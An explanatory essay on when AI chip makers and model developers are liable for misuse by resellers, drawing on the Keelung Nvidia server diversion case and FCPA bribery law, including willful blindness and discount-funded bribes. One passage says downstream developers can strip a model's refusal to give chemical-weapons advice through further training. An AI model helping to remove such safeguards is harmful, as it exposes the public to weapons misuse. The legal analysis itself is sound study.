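# When AI chip makers and model developers should be liable for misuse by their distributors and resellers

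## How AI chips and models reach their users, and the ways a seller can be liable

Companies that design AI chips or develop AI models often reach users only through intermediaries, such as server makers, distributors, resellers, cloud companies and brokers. Most of this trade is lawful, but some intermediaries supply users whom the law or the maker's terms exclude. For chips, the main concern is diversion, which means sending a controlled product to a user or country other than the one declared. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, nonetheless identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. For models, the concern is that an intermediary gives access to someone who uses the model for fraud,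 hacking or more serious harm.

Whether the maker should be liable in such cases is a fairly new question for AI, but bribery law has dealt with a version of it since 1977, when the United States passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), which bans bribing foreign officials. Companies that sell abroad often work through local agents and distributors, some of whom pay bribes. Prosecutors and company lawyers have had almost fifty years to work out what the seller should have known, asked and written down.

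### One sale, from chip designer to data center

On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in a case about 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, which US rules bar from sale to China. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) describes several of the accused as senior managers at Taiwanese firms and at the local branches of international ones. The details below are the prosecutors' account, which no court has yet confirmed.

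The chain had five links, according to the news site Domino Theory. Nvidia designed the chips, and Super Micro, an American company, built them into servers. Super Micro's Taiwan subsidiary sold the servers through Albatron Technology, a publicly listed distributor, to Flying Tiger Tech, a reseller. Flying Tiger declared that it would install the servers in Chief Telecom's data center in Taiwan.

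Nvidia, at the top of the supply chain, could check the end user only through paperwork and inspections. Super Micro could sell servers with Nvidia chips only to buyers on Nvidia's whitelist, which included Flying Tiger. For orders of more than eight high-end servers, staff also had to visit the client's site, according to a prosecutors' document cited in Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). A visit should have stopped this sale, because Chief Telecom's facility was too small for 130 servers. Prosecutors allege that a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office knew of the plan and assured his superiors that the site had passed.

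Super Micro was one step closer, but it had a listed distributor between itself and the reseller. According to a report in the trade paper Digitimes, cited by Domino Theory, that arrangement kept Super Micro from looking into where the money came from. Albatron knew its customer, Flying Tiger. According to prosecutors, Flying Tiger knew the real buyers, and its president took a profit of $21.21 million. Chief Telecom could see whether the servers had arrived, so it did not need to investigate anyone.

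Seventy-four of the 130 servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Taiwanese customs officers stopped the other 56, which were bound for Japan.

Prosecutors accuse at least one person at every company in the chain, including one Nvidia employee and two from Supermicro, so distance alone does not explain what went wrong. On their account, employees at both American companies had the information, but it did not reach the people who could have stopped the sale. The prosecutors have charged neither company. They said that both have "rigorous internal control procedures" and that the defendants knew this, according to Taipei Times (2026). Nvidia said it would work with the authorities. Supermicro told customers in its *Taiwan Business Update* (2026) that the authorities had confirmed it was not a target of the investigation, and it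 called multi-tier distribution "an industry-wide challenge".

The false end user can enter the chain at other points. In one US case, the Department of Justice alleges that three people named Thai companies as the supposed buyers of servers they meant to send to China. One of them allegedly ordered 750 servers, for about $170 million, directly from the manufacturer, a California hardware company. In another case, US prosecutors have charged the owner of EarthMade Computer, a California reseller. They allege that he ordered 27 restricted servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped to Kuala Lumpur. They also allege that a co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official the servers had gone to a buyer based in China. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, notes that the Department of Justice did not say who made the servers.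 The manufacturer may have seen only a sale to a small business in the same country.

### How much of Nvidia's trade goes through intermediaries

Nvidia's accounts do not show who ends up using its chips, partly because of how the company defines "direct" customers. Nvidia's *Segment Information* counts anyone who buys from Nvidia itself as a direct customer, including distributors, server makers and cloud companies. Anyone who buys from one of those is an indirect customer. A single direct customer accounted for 22% of revenue in fiscal year 2026 (which ended in January 2026), but that figure does not identify who ended up using the chips. Fortune (2025) made the same point about the two largest anonymous buyers in an earlier filing.

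The best available proxy is Nvidia's breakdown by type of buyer. In the quarter it reported on November 17, 2026, data center revenue was $107.6 billion. "Hyperscale" customers, the operators of the largest data centers, accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The other 44% came from smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises. That group's share was 31% a year earlier, according to Nvidia's figures.

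These figures don't separate direct sales from distributor sales, because a hyperscale company may buy its chips inside another firm's servers, and a small cloud company may buy directly from Nvidia. But a hyperscale company is a well-known business that usually runs the chips in its own buildings, so the seller has little doubt about where they are, whoever assembled the servers. Resellers like Flying Tiger matter more in the rest of the market, which nearly tripled in a year.

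### The routes a model can take

A chip is a physical object that can be in only one place at a time, whereas a developer can supply a model in several ways at once because it is software.

Direct access is the simplest way for a model to reach its users. A person opens an account with the developer and uses the model through an app, or a programmer connects to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The model stays on computers that the developer runs or rents, and the developer has a contract with the user.

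A cloud marketplace adds an intermediary between the developer and the customer. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, sells access to Amazon's own models and those of several other developers. The customer signs up with the cloud company, which handles the account and billing and so may know much more about the customer than the developer does.

The customer is often a business that builds a product on the model. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, gives the example of a company that makes a tool for reading lung X-rays. It buys a voice recognition model from another developer so that doctors can dictate their comments, and sells the finished tool to hospitals. The voice developer is two steps away from the doctor and three from the patient. Brown also warns that the customer-facing company, which may be small, may lack the power or access to fix problems that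 started further up the supply chain.

Some of these businesses also modify the model. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) call them downstream developers and point out that they can add to the risk by making the model more capable or by weakening its safeguards. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a downstream developer might then remove that refusal through further training, on purpose or by accident. The original developer cannot foresee every such change, and the downstream developer may know too little about the underlying model to judge the effects of its changes.

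Unauthorized brokers are the closest equivalent to Flying Tiger. A broker opens accounts under its own name or a false one and resells access, typically to people the developer would turn away, such as those in a country it does not serve. The developer sees a paying customer, but it may also see odd patterns of use because it still runs the model.

A developer that releases a model with open weights publishes the model's parameters, and anyone can download and run them. There may be no sale, account or list of users. Other companies can host the model and charge for it without asking permission for each customer, and the developer cannot withdraw copies that people already have.

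### What a claimant or prosecutor must prove

Lawyers sort liability largely by the state of mind the accuser has to prove. Suppose a server maker sells 100 servers to a reseller, who ships them to a banned buyer.

Intent is the hardest to show, because the accuser must prove that the server maker wanted the servers to reach the banned buyer, or made the sale for that purpose. Knowledge is easier to show, because the accuser need only prove that the sales director was aware the reseller would send the servers on, even if the director didn't care where they went. Courts often treat willful blindness as knowledge. A person is willfully blind if they believe a fact is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it.

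Recklessness means consciously taking a substantial and unjustified risk. The director is reckless if they did not know what the reseller would do, but noticed that the delivery address was a small office, realized there was a serious chance of diversion, and shipped anyway. Negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would take, whether or not anyone noticed the risk, so the server maker is liable if nobody looked up the address and a reasonable seller would have.

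Strict liability requires no proof of knowledge or carelessness. The server maker is liable even if it checked the address, visited the site and was fooled by an excellent forgery. But the accuser must still show that the seller did what the rule forbids. A strict rule against exporting without a license does not automatically cover a company that sold the goods at home to someone else who exported them. Much of the argument about chip makers is about this kind of sale.

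Each step down this list makes liability easier to prove and ignorance a weaker defense for the seller. It also exposes more sellers who did little or nothing wrong to liability.

Vicarious liability makes one party, usually an employer, answer for what another did, and it can combine with any of the standards above. In US federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime that its employee committed within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the directors knew nothing. The rule fits less well when employees deceive their employer for private gain. The Taiwanese prosecutors charged eight of their nine defendants with forgery and breach of trust, and breach of trust is broadly a wrong done to the person or company one works for. The prosecutors had limited options because, as Domino Theory points out, exporting advanced chips to China is not itself a crime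 in Taiwan.

A seller's liability for the acts of outside intermediaries depends largely on their type. An agent acts on the seller's behalf, usually for a commission, and the seller is often liable for what the agent does in that role. A distributor or reseller buys the product and resells it for its own account, so the law does not normally attribute its acts to the seller. A seller can therefore reduce its risk by turning its agents into distributors, but rules about what the seller itself knew or should have checked limit the reduction.

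The same conduct can also lead to three kinds of proceeding. In a criminal case, the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, usually including a guilty state of mind, and the result can be prison or a fine. In a regulatory case, an agency imposes a penalty or revokes a permission, on a lower standard of proof and sometimes under strict liability. In a private claim, someone who has suffered harm sues for compensation and must show that the defendant's conduct caused the harm.

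Chip companies have mainly had to worry about the first two. In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, penalized Applied Materials $252 million in a civil case. The company had illegally sent chipmaking equipment worth $126 million to China through a Korean subsidiary. In a criminal case, Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software, admitted in a plea agreement that employees had transferred sensitive technology to a Chinese university, as Fortune (2026) reported. Both cases concerned a company's own subsidiary or staff, and it is easier for the government to hold a company liable for their acts than for those of an independent reseller.

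Private claims are likely to matter more for models than for chips. A diverted chip harms national security, and it is hard to name a person who could sue over that. When someone uses a model to defraud a pensioner or break into a hospital's computers, there is an identifiable victim, although the victim would still have to trace the harm through the user and any intermediary to the developer.

### Why compare this with bribery

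A company that sells through a foreign agent is in a similar position to Nvidia or an AI developer. The person who breaks the law often works for another firm in another country. The seller earns money if the deal goes through, and a careful question might end it, so the seller has a financial reason not to ask. The wrongdoing is also hidden. A bribe may appear in the books as a consulting fee, much as the end-user documents in Keelung listed a Taiwanese address. Ordinary rules about intent work poorly under these conditions because a seller can arrange never to find out, and bribery law had to address that problem.

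The comparison with bribery has two limits. The first is that a bribe is paid to win the seller's contract, so the seller benefits from the crime itself, which helps a prosecutor explain why the company looked away. Misuse usually comes after the sale, when the seller already has its money. Diversion is a partial exception, because a smuggler buys servers in order to smuggle them and would not have ordered them otherwise. The comparison is much weaker for models. A developer gains perhaps a month's subscription from a fraudster and would generally be better off without that customer.

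The second limit is control, and a model developer can have more of it than any seller in a bribery case. A company cannot take back a bribe that its agent has paid, and a chip maker has little control over a server that has left the warehouse. A developer that has released open weights has also given up control, but one that runs its own model supplies it again with every request and can cut off an account the day it learns of a problem. At least from that day on, it is harder for the developer to argue that it could not have stopped the misuse.

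## When a company answers for a bribe paid by its agent or distributor

Most foreign bribes pass through someone other than the company that benefits. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries behind the main treaty against foreign bribery, studied 427 cases concluded between 1999 and 2014 for its *Foreign Bribery Report* (2014). Three out of four involved intermediaries. Sales agents, distributors and brokers accounted for 41% of cases, and corporate vehicles such as subsidiaries and offshore companies for another 35%.

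The FCPA gives US authorities three ways to hold the company liable. They can prove that it authorized or knew about the bribe. They can rely on ordinary agency law if the intermediary was its agent. If the company is listed in the United States, they can also penalize it for false records or weak financial controls without proving that it knew of any bribe.

### From "reason to know" to "knowing"

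Congress passed the FCPA in December 1977. Between 1974 and 1976, about 435 companies had told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, that they had made improper or questionable payments abroad (Brennan, 1990, *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Amendments of 1988*). Lawmakers expected companies to use middlemen to avoid liability, so they banned payments to "any person, while knowing or having reason to know" that some of the money would go to a foreign official.

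"Reason to know" is close to negligence. Suppose a sales director receives a file showing that an agent's commission has jumped from 5% to 25% and that the agent's brother buys equipment for the ministry. If she skims the file and notices nothing, she still has reason to know that a bribe is likely.

The penalty could be five years in prison, and critics asked whether such a loose phrase belonged in criminal law. Its defenders replied that 29 other federal provisions used it, but Brennan notes that 13 of those were civil or administrative. No court had interpreted the phrase in the FCPA, and the Department of Justice and the SEC, which both enforced the law, might have interpreted it differently from each other.

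In 1981 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that almost half of the companies responding to a survey rated the "reason to know" wording as inadequate to some degree. Opponents also argued that the law discouraged exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*. Fewer respondents supported that complaint. While 30% reported losing overseas business, about two thirds said the law had had little or no effect.

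Congress took eight years to change the law, and did so in a trade act signed in August 1988. The House of Representatives had wanted to make a company criminally liable if it consciously disregarded a high probability of bribery, and civilly liable if it recklessly disregarded a substantial risk that its agent would pay a bribe. When businesses objected, the House added a defense for companies that had done due diligence. Negotiators from the two chambers then dropped both the recklessness rule and the defense. Britain's Bribery Act of 2010 later took an approach similar to the House's, combining broad liability for companies with a defense for those that had adequate procedures.

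The 1988 act kept only the word "knowing" and defined it. A person knows that an intermediary will pass money to an official if they are aware of it, firmly believe it, or are aware that it is substantially certain to happen. Awareness of a high probability is also enough, unless the person actually believes that no bribe will be paid. The negotiators wrote that "simple negligence" and "mere foolishness" would not make anyone a criminal, but that managers could not escape liability by deliberately ignoring the signs of a bribe. Under this definition, the director who skimmed the file would not be guilty. She would be guilty under either version if she had noticed the commission, concluded that a bribe was likely and told the agent not to give her the details. Courts have since had to decide what counts as deliberate ignorance.

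Brennan thought the amendments had badly weakened the law and might prevent serious prosecutions. The largest penalties came decades later, but many of the later cases relied partly on agency law or the accounting provisions, so the penalties don't show that the definition of knowledge was harmless.

### What prosecutors must prove about the payment

In a criminal case over a payment through an intermediary, prosecutors must first show that the law covers the defendant. It covers US companies and citizens, companies whose securities are registered with the SEC, and others who act on US territory. They must then prove that the defendant:

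- paid, offered, promised or authorized something of value to a third party;
- knew that some of it would go to a foreign official, or that someone would offer or promise it to one;
- acted corruptly, meaning with the intent to make the official misuse their position; and
- did so to win or keep business.

There is usually also a requirement to show some use of interstate commerce, such as an email or a bank transfer.

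The Department of Justice and SEC's *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2020) gives the most detailed official account of these elements, but it is not binding. An individual is criminally liable only if they acted willfully, which broadly means they knew their conduct was unlawful. The Department of Justice must prove that a company had corrupt intent, but does not have to prove that it acted willfully.

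Someone can be guilty of bribery even if no official receives the money. In one case the guide describes, a New York real estate broker promised a middleman $2.5 million to bribe an official at a sovereign wealth fund, and paid $500,000 of it in advance. The middleman had no connection with the official and kept the money. The broker was still guilty because he had offered the money in order to bribe an official.

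Agents often receive large commissions that prosecutors can trace. A French bank and a US investment firm paid one sales agent more than $90 million to win business from state institutions in Libya, and the agent used part of the money to bribe officials. Together, the two companies paid about $600 million in penalties, according to the Department of Justice.

### When agency law makes knowledge at the top unnecessary

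A company is liable for its agents' crimes on the same terms as for its employees' crimes. The test for agency is control. When the intermediary is a subsidiary, the Department of Justice looks at how far the parent directs it, both in general and in the transaction at issue, and at how the two interact in practice as well as on paper. If the subsidiary is an agent, the law attributes both its acts and its knowledge to the parent.

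The aluminum company Alcoa had to answer for bribes paid through a consultant, even though the consultant was, on paper, partly a distributor. Alcoa's subsidiaries used the consultant, who was based in London and had connections to Bahrain's royal family, in selling alumina, the raw material for aluminum, to a smelter controlled by the government of Bahrain. In 2014 the SEC found that more than $110 million in corrupt payments had gone to Bahraini officials. The money came from the consultant's commissions and from markups on alumina that the consultant bought from Alcoa and resold to the smelter.

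One subsidiary, Alcoa World Alumina, pleaded guilty to violating the anti-bribery provisions, and the criminal and SEC cases together cost the group $384 million. The SEC held the parent company, Alcoa, liable because the subsidiaries were its agents, without finding that any of the parent's officers, directors or employees had knowingly taken part. Alcoa settled, so no court tested that reasoning. If it is right, the knowledge requirement does little to protect a parent that controls its subsidiaries. The reasoning would be hard to extend to an independent reseller, which has its own owners and can usually refuse the seller's instructions.

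### Liability for bad records and weak controls

Congress included accounting provisions in the 1977 act because companies that pay bribes usually have to disguise them in their books. The provisions apply to companies with securities registered with the SEC, mostly companies whose shares trade in the United States.

These companies must keep records that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. They must also maintain internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that staff spend money and dispose of assets only as management has authorized. The 1988 amendments defined "reasonable" as what would satisfy "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". As Brennan points out, Congress did not limit the duties to errors large enough to matter to investors, so a company can break the rules over a small sum.

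The SEC can bring a civil case without proving that anyone at headquarters knew of a bribe. If a subsidiary's sales manager records a bribe as a consulting fee, the parent's consolidated books are wrong too, and the parent may be liable for them. The records rule therefore comes close to strict liability, while the controls rule is more like negligence. In criminal cases, however, prosecutors have had to prove since 1988 that the defendant knowingly falsified records, got around the controls or failed to put them in place. If a US company owns 50% or less of a foreign firm, it need only make a good-faith effort to get that firm to keep proper accounts.

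Oracle paid the SEC $2 million in 2012 even though the SEC did not allege that anyone had bribed an official. Employees of Oracle's Indian subsidiary had arranged for distributors to hold about $2.2 million outside the company's books. The SEC said the hidden money created a risk of bribery or embezzlement.

These provisions apply to Nvidia and Supermicro, which are both listed in the United States, but they would be less useful against chip diversion than against bribery. A company that funds a bribe misstates in its books what the money was for, whereas a company whose servers end up in China may have recorded the sale correctly, including the price and the buyer's name. The SEC could argue that controls on where products go are accounting controls. But a federal judge rejected a comparable argument in 2024, when he dismissed the SEC's claim that poor cybersecurity at the software company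 SolarWinds was a failure of accounting controls.

### How a discount can fund a bribe

A seller is harder to hold liable for a bribe paid by a distributor than for one paid by an agent. The seller pays its agent a commission, which can be questioned, but a distributor pays the seller. Agency law is also less likely to apply, because a distributor trades for its own account. It often sets its own resale price, and the seller may never learn what the final customer paid.

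The seller can still fund a bribe by charging the distributor less. Suppose a software maker has a list price of 100 and normally gives its distributor a discount of 20. The distributor pays 80, charges a ministry 100 and keeps 20 to cover its costs and profit. Then a salesperson asks headquarters to approve a discount of 35, saying that a competitor has offered the ministry a lower price. Headquarters approves it, and the distributor now pays 65.

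If the story is true, the ministry pays 85 and the distributor still earns 20. If it is false, the ministry still pays 100, and the distributor keeps its usual 20 and has 15 left to pay the official who chose the product.

| | Distributor pays | Ministry pays | Distributor's margin | Left for a bribe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal sale | 80 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Special discount passed on | 65 | 85 | 20 | 0 |
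| Special discount kept | 65 | 100 | 35 | 15 |

The software maker has given up 15 in revenue, but its sales ledger is identical in the last two cases. It can tell them apart by finding out what the ministry paid. That may be easy if the government publishes its contracts, and hard if the distributor keeps its prices confidential. The Department of Justice lists unreasonably large distributor discounts as a warning sign.

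An employee who grants the discount knowing what the extra 15 is for can violate the anti-bribery provisions, even though the employer pays the distributor nothing. To bring that case, prosecutors need evidence of what the employee knew. Against a listed company, the SEC can instead ask why headquarters approved the discount without checking the reason for it.

### Microsoft, Oracle and SAP

Microsoft's Hungarian subsidiary used a scheme of this kind between 2013 and 2015. Its executives and staff told Microsoft that steep discounts were needed to sell software licenses to government agencies through resellers. The agencies did not get the lower prices, and the difference helped pay for bribes. In 2019 the subsidiary paid about $8.75 million and admitted the facts in a non-prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors bring no charge if the company meets certain conditions. Microsoft itself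 paid the SEC about $16.6 million. The SEC relied on the accounting provisions, so it did not need to show that anyone at Microsoft's headquarters knew about the bribes.

In 2022, Oracle settled a second SEC case for about $23 million, without admitting or denying the findings. This time the SEC found that subsidiaries in India, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates had built up secret funds and used them to bribe officials. It applied both the anti-bribery and the accounting provisions.

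In one Indian deal, the customer was a transport company majority-owned by the railways ministry. Sales staff asked for a 70% discount on the software, citing intense competition. An Oracle employee in France had to approve a discount of that size, and did so without asking for documents. There was no competition, because the customer had specified Oracle products, and the approver could have learned this from the customer's public website. One salesperson kept a spreadsheet, which the approver had no access to, listing $67,000 as the "buffer" available for payments to a particular official.

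The German software company SAP also settled twice. In 2016 the SEC found that an SAP executive had obtained discounts of up to 82% for a reseller in Panama, which used the extra margin to fund bribes. SAP paid about $3.9 million under the accounting provisions. In 2024 SAP admitted paying bribes through intermediaries to officials in South Africa and Indonesia, and the SEC's findings covered five more countries. SAP was charged with conspiracy to violate the anti-bribery and books-and-records provisions. It entered a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company meets its terms for a set period. SAP agreed to pay more than $220 million in this second settlement, and it stopped paying sales commissions to third parties worldwide.

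Employees of all three companies took part in the schemes, so these settlements don't show what would happen to a seller whose independent reseller paid bribes on its own initiative and deceived everyone at the seller. The Keelung case is similarly limited as a guide, because prosecutors there allege that employees of Nvidia and Supermicro were involved but have charged neither company.

### Enforcement since the 2025 pause

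On February 10, 2025, President Trump signed an order that generally paused enforcement of the FCPA, arguing that the law made it harder for American companies to compete (Weiss, 2025, *Trump pauses enforcement of foreign bribery law*). The order told the attorney general to open no new investigations for 180 days, with some exceptions, while she reviewed how the Justice Department used the law. The statute did not change, and the law firm Arnold & Porter reminded companies in *President Trump Presses Pause on FCPA Enforcement* (2025) that bribery was still illegal.

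Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche issued new guidelines on June 9, 2025, and investigations resumed. He told prosecutors to focus on individuals and to prioritize cases involving drug cartels and other international criminal groups, bribery that takes business from American companies, threats to national security, and serious misconduct rather than routine business courtesies. The guidelines don't bind the SEC, which can still bring civil cases under the accounting provisions.

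There have been few corporate cases. In November 2025 Comcel, a Guatemalan mobile phone company, agreed to pay $118 million in a case where prosecutors linked some of the bribe money to drug trafficking. In July 2026 Scoular, an agricultural company in Nebraska, agreed to a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. It was only the second corporate FCPA resolution of 2026, and the first that year in which prosecutors did not decline to charge the company, according to the law firm Paul Weiss' *U.S. Agricultural Company Enters Into $10M FCPA Resolution*.

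For six years, Scoular's customs brokers paid Mexican officials about $2,000 per train to let shipments cross the border despite failed inspections, then billed Scoular for "reinspection fees". Scoular admitted authorizing $414,351 in bribes, which saved it about $6.5 million in fees and costs, according to Compliance Podcast Network's *The Scoular DPA Part 3*. Its criminal penalty was $9,769,521, and it forfeited a sum equal to the bribes, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCPA and National Security Objectives Align* (2026). Scoular is privately owned, so the accounting provisions did not apply, and prosecutors charged it with conspiracy to violate the anti-bribery provisions.

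The case also fits the new priorities because some of the money allegedly went to people associated with a cartel. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Recent FCPA Resolution Points to DOJ's Focus on Cartels* (2026) notes that prosecutors pursued the case even though Scoular did not know this. Scoular had authorized bribes to officials, and the law did not require it to know where the money went afterwards.

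Older cases have continued, too. In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed a charge that the trading firm Freepoint Commodities had bribed Brazilian officials, after the firm met the terms of its deferred prosecution agreement, according to Law360's *Commodities Firm Escapes Brazilian Bribery Case*. That month a jury convicted Asante Berko, a former investment banker, over a scheme to bribe officials in Ghana for a Turkish energy company. In October two more people pleaded guilty to FCPA conspiracies, as Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports. One of them, Charles Finkel, had worked for the Brazilian subsidiary of a Swiss security printing company. Prosecutors said his consulting company sent more than $14 million to a Brazilian tax official through over 70 payments to a company owned by the official's wife.

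In November 2026 the Justice Department announced its first case under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, a 2023 law aimed at foreign officials who demand or take bribes. Such a case may still lead prosecutors to the companies that dealt with the official, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026).

Even so, *A Year Later* (Nephew, 2026) argues that the pause, staff cuts and the reversal of some sanctions have weakened American anti-corruption enforcement. A company that pays bribes through its distributors is probably less likely to be prosecuted now than in 2024. But prosecutors generally have five years to charge foreign bribery, so a bribe paid in December 2026 could still lead to charges in 2031, under a different president.

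## Willful blindness: when avoiding knowledge counts as knowledge

Courts have long refused to excuse people who suspect a crime but avoid learning for certain. Lawyers call this willful blindness, willful ignorance or conscious avoidance. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a stranger had paid a man $100 to drive a car into the United States. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment, and the driver said he had not known about the drugs. The court upheld his conviction because the jury could treat his ignorance as knowledge if it came entirely from a decision not to learn the truth. *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (Husak and Callender, 1994) describes *Jewell* as probably the leading case on willful blindness.

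### The FCPA's definition and the Supreme Court's test

The FCPA's 1988 definition of "knowing" contains a version of this rule. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 78dd–2*, a person knows of a circumstance if they are "aware of a high probability" that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. The belief need not be reasonable, so a gullible manager who trusts a corrupt agent is not guilty, though a jury may not believe that the manager was that gullible.

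The definition does not mention deliberate avoidance. Congress used almost the same words as the Model Penal Code, an influential model statute from 1962, which does not require deliberate avoidance either, according to Simons (2022).

The main authority on willful blindness is the Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a civil case. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied all but the cosmetic features of a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and sold the copies to an American company. It had bought its sample in Hong Kong, where SEB's fryers carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's design. He missed SEB's patent and cleared the product. The justices could think of no reason for keeping this from the lawyer except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability".

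The court held that a person is willfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately act to avoid learning of it. A lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. Eight justices rejected that test as too loose but found Pentalpha liable under the stricter one.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, *Global-Tech* was the first case in which the Supreme Court let willful blindness replace actual knowledge, and the ruling may extend to every federal crime that requires knowledge. The ruling did not change the FCPA, which has its own definition of knowledge. A prosecutor could therefore argue that awareness of a high probability of bribery is enough under the FCPA, even if the defendant did not deliberately avoid learning the truth.

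### One order, three states of mind

Suppose a reseller in Malaysia orders 200 servers for a named data center. The server maker has a report on file that the building has enough power for only 20. The servers end up in China.

The sales director is merely negligent if she never opens the report. She is reckless if she reads it, sees the risk and ships the servers anyway. She is willfully blind if she reads it, concludes that the servers are very probably going to China, and cancels a site visit so that nobody can confirm it.

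Recklessness and willful blindness are the hardest to tell apart. Husak and Callender argue that everyone who is willfully blind is also reckless, but that willfully blind people stay ignorant in order to keep a defense in case they are caught. The director in a hurry does not have that motive.

Never arranging a visit may also leave no evidence, unlike canceling one. But the federal appeals court in New York has accepted that some deals are so overwhelmingly suspicious that failing to ask questions itself proves deliberate avoidance.

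### What Frederic Bourke suspected

That court heard the best-known FCPA case on willful blindness, *United States v. Kozeny*. The facts below come from the Second Circuit's *USA v. Bourke* (2011).

Frederic Bourke, a co-founder of the accessories company Dooney & Bourke, invested in a plan to buy Azerbaijan's state oil company in a planned privatization. The promoter, Viktor Kozeny, had agreed to pay officials an "entry fee" of $8 million to $12 million and to give them two-thirds of the investment vouchers. Between May and September 1998, the conspirators wired nearly $7 million in intended bribes to Swiss accounts. The privatization never happened, and Bourke's investment company lost about $8 million.

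Bourke knew that corruption was widespread in Azerbaijan and that Kozeny was nicknamed the "Pirate of Prague". Kozeny's lawyer, Hans Bodmer, testified that he had explained the scheme to Bourke during a walk in Baku. Bourke also asked one of Kozeny's employees several times whether Kozeny had given "them" enough money.

Prosecutors used this evidence mainly to argue that Bourke actually knew about the bribes. But Bodmer had trouble saying when the walk took place, and a memo from his own law firm denied any specific knowledge of corrupt payments. So it mattered that the jury could also convict Bourke for avoiding the truth.

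Part of the evidence that Bourke avoided knowledge was how he organized his investment. He asked his lawyers about bribes, and they warned him that investors could be liable. He and another investor then arranged for separate American companies to shield them from liability for any corrupt payments. Bourke joined the boards of those companies rather than the board of Kozeny's main company, which let him take part without learning what the main company was doing. He also didn't ask his lawyers to investigate, although a lawyer for another potential investor had investigated. That lawyer met Bodmer, warned of a possible FCPA problem and called the deal "a dumb investment", and his client didn't invest.

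The court considered a recorded phone call from May 1999 the strongest evidence of avoidance. Bourke asked the other investor and their lawyers what they would do if someone at Kozeny's company told them over dinner about a bribe: "You got knowledge of it. What do you do with that?" But the call took place about eight months after the last of those wire transfers, so it is better evidence of how Bourke thought about unwelcome information than of what he suspected when he invested.

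### The argument over the jury instruction

The trial judge told jurors that they could find knowledge if Bourke was aware of a high probability of a fact and "consciously and intentionally avoided confirming that fact", and did so "because he wanted to be able to deny knowledge". They could not find knowledge if he was merely negligent, or if he failed to ask but actually believed the deal was legal. The instruction was therefore more favorable to Bourke than the statute's text, which requires neither avoidance nor a motive.

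Bourke argued on appeal that there was no evidence he had avoided learning the truth, and that prosecutors could not argue avoidance after arguing that he actually knew. The court replied that the same facts can support a finding of either avoidance or actual knowledge. It added that a defendant is unlikely to announce that he wants to hear no more so that he can deny knowing about a crime.

Bourke also argued that the testimony about the other investor's research invited jurors to convict him for being less careful than someone else. This concern is serious because courts usually decide negligence by comparing the defendant with a careful person. The court allowed the testimony because Bourke had access to the same sources, including Bodmer, and the judge had told jurors not to convict for negligence. By the same reasoning, a rival's discovery that a reseller is a front would count against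 a chip maker only if the chip maker could have consulted the same sources.

In 2009 the jury convicted Bourke of conspiring to violate the FCPA and of lying to investigators, but acquitted him of conspiring to launder money. The appeals court upheld the convictions in 2011. The verdict does not show whether jurors thought he knew about the bribes or had avoided finding out.

### How US export rules define knowledge

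The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the Export Administration Regulations, defines knowledge of a circumstance to include "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". It infers that awareness from "conscious disregard of facts known to a person" or from willful avoidance of facts. The regulations have used the phrase "high probability" since 1996, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement.

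| | Belief required | Deliberate avoidance required? | Exception for sincere contrary belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCPA text | High probability | No | Yes |
| Bourke jury instruction | High probability | Yes, in order to deny knowledge | Yes |
| *Global-Tech* | High probability | Yes | Not stated |
| EAR | High probability | No, conscious disregard is enough | Not stated |

The EAR reach further than the FCPA in three ways. They explicitly cover future events, while the FCPA's high-probability clause covers only existing circumstances. This matters because liability usually depends on whether a chip maker knew what a reseller would do after the sale. The EAR also have no exception for sincere belief, so a director who trusted a reseller's flimsy explanation would find it harder to defend herself. Finally, BIS can bring a civil case, which has a lower standard of proof than a criminal trial.

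The EAR also list "reason to know" as a variant of "knowledge" and give both terms the same definition. Read literally, someone therefore has "reason to know" only if they are aware of a high probability, even though the phrase resembles the negligence standard that Congress removed from the FCPA in 1988. The U.S. Treasury's *Knowledge* (2024), a definition from a different set of rules, instead lists "reason to know" as a separate kind of knowledge, alongside awareness of a high probability.

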